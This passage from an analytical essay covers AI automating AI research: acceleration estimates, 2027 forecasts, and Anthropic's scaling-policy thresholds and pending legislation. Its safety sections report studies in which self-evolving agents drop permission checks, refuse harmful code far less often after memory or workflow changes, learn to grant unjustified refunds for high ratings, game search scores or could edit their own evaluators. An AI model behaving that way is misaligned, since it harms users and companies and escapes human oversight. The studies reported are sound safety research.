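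To estimate the elasticity, they looked at how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their spending between compute and staff from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute can probably replace labor easily. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, well into the range where the two are substitutes.

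But a researcher in 2024 needed far more compute for a useful experiment than one in 2014, because the leading models had become much larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments near the scale of the leading models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra labour would add nothing without more experiments.

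The same data therefore support either side, depending on what counts as an input. They are also weak, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of a company's training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. In the second version, the assumption implies that the number of large experiments never changed. Anthropic now proposes to publish figures on how it allocates compute. If other companies did the same, those figures would replace this assumption.

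### Replies from 2026

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies the compute argument to METR's estimate. The post uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

This is the borderline case, with an elasticity of 1. Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute, since extra ideas are of little use until someone can test them. Assuming compute grew in proportion to their productivity, Tadepalli finds that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's 80%.

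METR's conclusion about training compute doesn't settle this, because Anthropic could have increased its compute for experiments without making its final training runs grow any faster. Tadepalli's assumption needs evidence too, since a strong incentive to get more chips doesn't show that Anthropic could get them. If the assumption is right, part of Anthropic's speed-up depended on additional chips, which better software can't supply, and the same AI assistance on fixed hardware would have helped less. By Greenblatt's formula, software progress would be about 0.45% faster if the 1% saving from AlphaEvolve's kernel applied to all of Google's research compute.

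Small experiments can get around the bottleneck if their results carry over to large models, but many results do not. In an example with invented numbers from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), mixture-of-experts models might be only 1.1 times as efficient as ordinary ones in a small training run but 4 times as efficient in a run with 100,000 times the compute. A company that tested the idea only on small models would see little reason to use it.

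Such algorithms also mean that past estimates of r may be too high for a software-only explosion, in which the hardware stays fixed. Past improvements came while training runs were growing, and some of them helped only because of that growth. Davidson agrees that this counts against an explosion, but thinks the effect is small because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Training compute presumably grows too little in that time to inflate the measurements much. This conclusion depends on a guess about what companies do internally, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

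Training data could also be a bottleneck. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han combined the publicly known training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of each year. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it only 3.7 times as efficient. An AI that is good at inventing architectures would therefore have been working on the smaller source of progress. But much of the work on data is extracting and filtering text, which AI can also do. Patel and Han's models were also tiny, with at most 10¹⁹ calculations per training run, so the experiment may have missed model improvements of the kind Davidson describes.

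Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. This total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), though a commenter there points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

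Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects that as AI takes on more of the work on algorithms, progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow, according to the Chinese-language IT之家 article *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

These disclosures weaken the claim that better models always require much larger training runs. They don't resolve the dispute about experiments, because a company might find a more efficient training method only after thousands of experiments that together use more compute than the final run. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits the view that labour and compute are hard to substitute for each other.

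Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. These findings are some evidence for the third and fourth premises. However, a company that is still buying more chips would not yet notice the limit that the sceptics expect on fixed hardware, so the findings are better evidence about the coming year at Anthropic than about a software-only explosion.

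### Evidence of acceleration so far

Research systems that improve themselves provide another test, on a much smaller scale. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, September 2026) surveys methods that change their own training data, memory, harness or editing procedure. It finds that these systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing more of them, but that existing studies "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement".

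The survey distinguishes repeated optimisation, which may only make a system better at its tasks, from recursive improvement, which also requires the system to get better at making improvements. It identifies the main obstacles for these systems as the quality of feedback, interactions between successive changes and the lack of independent validation.

Small automatic loops have far fewer resources than a whole company, so their failure to show acceleration is only weak evidence that a company couldn't achieve it. A company can also combine AI with human judgement, which may correct the mistakes that stop a small loop. METR's estimate covers this larger process but compares only two periods. To show acceleration, the pace would have to rise again because of AI.

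### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

Some forecasters expect the process to move very quickly from here. The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and reaches superintelligence during 2027. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a *superhuman AI researcher* would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they mean roughly an AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the world's best human researchers with no AI. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

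The biggest reason for the change was METR's report. Lifland and colleagues conclude from it that AI alone has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times the historical rate. This fits METR's figures, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Lifland and colleagues note that speeding up overall progress 1.7 times is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In Greenblatt's formula, that speedup would take about 2.6 times as much labour with the same compute.

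They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's *research taste*, its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI increases their output | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on the share of tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
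| Extend the growing benefit to research from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Simple model by Davidson that assumes a software explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The first three methods reach 2027 or 2028 by extending current trends, without any further speed-up from automation, so this part of the forecast does not depend on the third premise. One can therefore expect AI to take over AI research soon and still doubt that progress will accelerate afterwards. The last two methods include the feedback from better AI, and the full model gives the earliest date. That date is later if the model's runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026.

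The methods agree closely, but several rely on data from the same company, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. If the 1.7-fold estimate is too high, the error affects more than one row. With METR's lower figure of 1.4 for the total acceleration, which includes other companies' models, AI's contribution would be about 1.3 times. If AI accounts for half of a doubling, the upper limit on Tadepalli's estimate, its contribution would be about 1.4 times.

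A speed-up of this size was also very unlikely under the group's own model. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would make progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Either the model was too conservative or the new estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues mostly blame the model, but call their analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary. They published quickly because they consider the subject urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors, but doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

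Their forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, which they later raised to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their expected dates had hardly changed. By November they thought the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Both the February and November figures can be correct, because the first covers many kinds of prediction and the second covers only how much AI speeds up research. But the November figure depends much more on one company and on evidence that outsiders mostly can't see.

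A superhuman AI researcher would take over the remaining human work, removing the limit that Amdahl's law places on partly automated research. It would still need computers for its experiments, and each discovery would still leave fewer easy ones to make. If r were 0.5, progress would speed up greatly at first, but the speed-up would fade. Progress would accelerate as the argument predicts if r were 1.5 and there were enough compute for experiments.

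## Safety and oversight when AI systems design AI systems

AI systems already do part of the work of designing AI systems, whether or not this will accelerate progress, and that raises three concerns. An evolved agent may lose safety properties that its designers relied on. People may be unable to review changes as fast as AI systems make them. Faster progress may leave less time for safety research. These problems can occur separately. For example, a slow search could remove a safeguard that nobody thought to test, and a company that carefully reviewed every change could still run out of time to learn how to control a much more capable model.

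### Why a search drops untested safeguards

Suppose a coding agent asks for permission before it deletes files, and the benchmark measures only how many bugs it fixes. If an edit removes the permission request without affecting the score, the search treats the two versions as equally good. If the request sometimes delays the agent enough to lower its score, the search favors the version without it. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents, an agent that solves 52% of tasks gets a 10% higher weight than one that solves 50%, if both have equally many children. This advantage applies in every round, and the safeguard's benefit is never counted. A benchmark of legitimate tasks also gives no credit for refusing harmful requests, and any refusal on it can only lower the score.

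*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that if compliance with safety rules falls by 1% per generation, too little to notice at the time, it falls by about 40% over 50 generations. This is a calculation rather than a measurement, and few searches build on so many successive edits. In the run logs that Pelleriti and colleagues collected, the best programs were typically four to six edits from the starting program, which at the same rate would mean a loss of 4 to 6%. But an agent that keeps learning through months of use could go through far more changes, and a single edit can remove a safeguard completely.

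One remedy is to score agents on safety as well as task performance. If a weighted total combines the two scores, a large enough gain on tasks can offset a loss of safety. Rejecting every agent that fails the safety tests is stricter, but it protects only the properties those tests cover. The fall in reward hacking over the AIDE² run suggests that selection doesn't always make agents less safe.

### Experiments on self-evolving agents

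Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents before and after they changed their weights, memory or *workflow* (the order and purpose of their model calls). They also tested agents that built or imported tools. The clearest numbers come from requests for harmful code:

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After a warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
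| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful request succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful request succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

In the memory experiment, an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on SWE-bench for three rounds and wrote down helpful strategies. The agent then received the harmful requests with these strategies in its prompt. It refused far less often, even though the model's weights had not changed and the strategies came from ordinary bug fixing. About half of the requests it no longer refused still failed. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules undid only part of the damage.

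The workflow experiment is closest to the harness searches by Hu and colleagues. A search method called AFlow spent 20 iterations improving a workflow for short Python problems, starting from a single call to Qwen2.5-72B. The best workflow makes three independent attempts and has the model choose among them. The code looks harmless, but the selection step tends to prefer detailed answers, including detailed harmful ones. If each attempt refused 36.3% of the time independently and the selector always preferred an answer to a refusal, the system would refuse only when all three attempts did, or

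0.363³ ≈ 4.8%

of the time. This is close to the measured 5.6%, but the match may be partly coincidence, because the model ran at a low temperature and its three attempts were probably similar. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run also tries a task several times and has a model choose, so it might have the same weakness.

Changing the weights also made models less safe. Shao and colleagues found this in every model they tested that had invented its own coding tasks and trained on them, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. With one of these training methods, safety measured every ten steps declined gradually over 200 steps. Further safety training raised one evolved model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

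Memory can cause a much more sudden change. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. Regular tests, which can catch a gradual decline early, may come too late to prevent damage from a sudden change.

Another test used 40 hand-written cases in which the agent's memory contained earlier actions and the ratings they had received. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time chose actions that had earned high ratings but harmed the user or the company. Without the memories, no model did so. Because people wrote the memories, the test shows how strongly such records can influence an agent but not how often an agent would collect them by itself.

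The evidence on tools is weaker. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could write a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where security mattered. For example, it might write a program to unpack archives and later run it on an archive designed to overwrite files outside the chosen folder. The agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. But a model that writes insecure code would also do so without evolving, so this doesn't show that evolution made the agents less safe. Evolution does let the flaw persist and reach new tasks.

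The agents were also poor at spotting malicious code hidden in public software projects. The best model refused only 7.3% of 371 infected projects. When Shao and colleagues told it to assess each project's safety, it refused 69.0%. Much of the failure therefore came from not asking the agent to check, which is easy to fix. Even with the instruction, though, the agent accepted almost a third of the infected projects.

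All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may behave differently. Later studies use more careful designs. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tests whether learning from harmless tasks alone can make agents less safe. The agents learn from tasks on simulated websites or in a simulated household, then receive a separate set of harmful requests.

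*SEABench* (2026) criticises earlier studies for comparing agents before and after evolution without establishing which change caused which failure. Its benchmark keeps the weights fixed and is meant to trace each failure to something the agent learned. For the customer-service agent, one could delete the memory of the refund, repeat the same request several times and see whether the agent still gives money away. A developer who knows the cause can remove it without discarding everything else the agent has learned.

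### Code that people can read but cannot predict

Evolved code is easier to oversee than updated weights. A programmer can read the code, see what changed and reverse a single edit, but nobody can predict the effect of millions of changed weights by reading them.

Reviewing the code from a single search is manageable. If 150 proposals have 200 lines each and a reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, reading all of them takes 100 hours, but the reviewer can skip the programs that the search discarded. AIDE², for example, accepted only seven rewrites in its main run, few enough for one person to study closely. Review is much harder at a company whose agents change thousands of files every day.

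Some safety problems also can't be found by reading the code, however many people review it. A reviewer could understand the three-attempt workflow in a few minutes but could not tell from the code that refusals would fall from 36% to 6%, because that depends on how the model responds, and so on its weights. Even a short, well-written harness therefore needs safety tests after every change that could affect the model's behaviour.

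An agent's explanations of its own changes can help a reviewer decide where to look. In *Hyperagents*, one agent that predicted whether a conference would accept a paper began keeping notes on its changes. In one note, it wrote that a new version had predicted acceptance for 94% of papers, and it attributed this to an overcorrection in the previous edit. A reviewer can check the 94% against the logged results, but the proposed cause is only the model's guess. Testing it would require undoing the edit and running the agent again.

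The part of an agent that edits other parts deserves the closest review. *Hyperagents* also tests an evolved editing procedure on an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Over 50 steps, the evolved procedure raised the score of a basic grading agent from zero to 0.62, while the original procedure achieved a median gain of zero. Part of the gain came from learning to produce answers in the required format. Still, the result shows that an agent's way of editing can carry over to new work. A tendency to remove inconvenient checks might carry over too, although the experiment did not test that.

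### Safeguards in self-modification experiments

*Hyperagents* ran all agent-written code in *sandboxes*, isolated environments that prevent a program from affecting the rest of the computer. The sandboxes had no general internet access, and limits on time, memory and computation stopped runaway programs. The researchers recorded every prompt, tool call, code change and failure, published the logs and had people supervise the experiments. The Darwin Gödel Machine also used sandboxes and time limits, and kept an archive that lets people trace each agent's ancestry.

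A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do during the experiment, but it doesn't show that the final agent is safe to use outside it. Logs help people find out what went wrong, but only if someone reads them. Hidden test tasks prevent an agent from copying the answers, but *Hyperagents* acknowledges that an agent can still game the scores used during the search.

In the main experiments, the agents also could not change how the search scored them or chose parents. This is a strong safeguard, because an agent that could edit its evaluator could give itself a perfect score. But it limits self-improvement, so researchers have a reason to relax it. The team has already tried letting agents improve the rule for choosing parents, and describes editable evaluation as a promising direction. The team also warns that self-improving systems could eventually change faster than people can audit them,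 and that current safeguards may then become impractical.

Anthropic has described a similar risk for a whole company. It "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it uses Claude to speed up its own work, according to the securities filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic plans to log all critical AI-development activity and have AI systems search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. These systems could review far more activity than people can, but they might miss the same problems as the model that wrote the code, so people would still need to check a sample of their judgements.

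### Using the same methods for safety research

Suppose a reliable test for hidden goals in a model takes two years to develop. At the normal pace of AI progress, the finished test has to work on models two years ahead of today's. If that pace doubles and safety research does not speed up, the models will be four years ahead, measured at the normal pace. If AI also doubles the speed of safety research, the test takes one year and the models will again be two years ahead. If AI doubles the speed of only half of the safety work, the test takes 18 months and the models will be three years ahead.

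Safety therefore depends on how much AI helps safety research relative to capabilities research. Searches for safety failures are good candidates for automation, because people can check each failure. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system for finding *jailbreaks*, prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The goal was to do at least as well as the hundreds of outside participants in the company's bug bounties, which pay people for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic compared the system with bounties on its biological-weapons safeguards and judged that it had met the goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

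This is good evidence that AI can speed up one kind of safety work, but weaker evidence for tasks without a reliable score, such as deciding which risks matter. If AI mainly speeds up work with clear scores, it may help capabilities research more than safety research.

Supporters of continued development also argue that the size of the risk is not fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that it depends on the choices of developers and governments, including how carefully they train models, how well they can inspect them and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. That makes safety research valuable but does not settle how fast development should go. Someone who accepts the argument could still want a slower pace, to give these choices time to reduce the risk.

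Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious objection to pausing alone. But every leading company can make the same argument about the others, so it supports a shared limit better than it supports continuing without one.

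### What happens when a company reaches its threshold

Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It gives two ways to reach the threshold for automated AI research. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to greater acceleration.

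The doubling refers to results rather than researchers' productivity. If more computing power and better algorithms each normally improve models by a factor of 3 in a year, the combined gain is a factor of 9. Twice that pace means two years' progress in one, or a factor of 81. The pace must also be double the fastest progress the company has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

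On 10 November 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met this threshold. Zinner notes that Anthropic based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that this model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. These judgements are compatible because a company's research can speed up before any single model can replace its researchers.

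Counting expected progress is sensible, since benchmarks measure models only after the research behind them is finished. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that time was low. METR calculated that the private version of the report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, just short of a doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. However, outsiders cannot check a decision based on expected progress without seeing the forecasts, which remain largely confidential.

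Anthropic can continue development after crossing the threshold, but it must undertake ambitious security projects, keep more complete logs, systematically test its models' tendencies, and have at least one independent outside expert review its risk reports. Earlier versions of the policy included a commitment to pause, which Williams and Freund discuss in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That condition will be hard to meet because several companies are so close in capability.

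The 2025 versions of two other companies' frameworks set different thresholds. OpenAI's lower level covered models that helped each researcher as much as a skilled mid-career engineer would, and it required stronger security. Its highest level covered a superhuman research agent or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. At that level, OpenAI would have halted further development until it had defined adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework had one level for AI that substantially accelerated progress and another for AI that could fully automate any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. Both levels required stronger security and a review of the safety case. A doubling like the one METR estimated at Anthropic would have fallen far short of OpenAI's fivefold threshold for halting development. Anthropic's threshold gives an earlier warning than that one but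 has milder consequences.

### Proposed limits and a research exemption

Binding rules could remove some of the pressure to keep up with competitors. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three major measures to regulate the most advanced AI, but none was law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

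The SAFE AI Act bears most directly on AI-driven research. Its three sponsors announced an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. The act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A growth limit could apply when a company uses an unreleased model to design the next one, which a rule covering only releases would not restrict.

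Such a limit needs an agreed measure of growth. Estimates of Anthropic's recent acceleration differ widely, so a company could comply by one measure and break the limit by another. Delay is also a problem, since most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, according to Hashim and colleagues. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would become 32 times as long in that period.

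In the European Union, the dispute is over whether existing law covers this work. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. A broad reading could exempt a model that a company uses only to develop its successor, however capable it is. A narrower reading is also possible, because the Act counts a company's own use of an AI system within the EU as putting it into service, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that runs experiments inside a company is both a subject of research and a working tool, and the exemption was not written with such a clear overlap in mind.
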